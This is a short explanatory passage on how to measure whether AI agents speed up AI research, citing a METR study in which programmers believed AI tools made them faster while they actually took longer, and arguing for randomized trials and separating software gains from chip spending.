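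People's impressions of their own speed can't safely replace measurement. Several AI researchers told Eth and Davidson that an early coding assistant had roughly doubled their programming productivity. But in a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved so much that the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to run experiments in AI research itself that randomly assign which projects may use agents.

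Even if such an experiment found that agents had doubled the speed of research, that alone would not be an intelligence explosion, because progress would slow down again if problems became harder faster than agents improved. To find out whether the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating, AI companies would have to measure how quickly their software improves as agents take over more of the work, and separate that from the effect of buying more chips.
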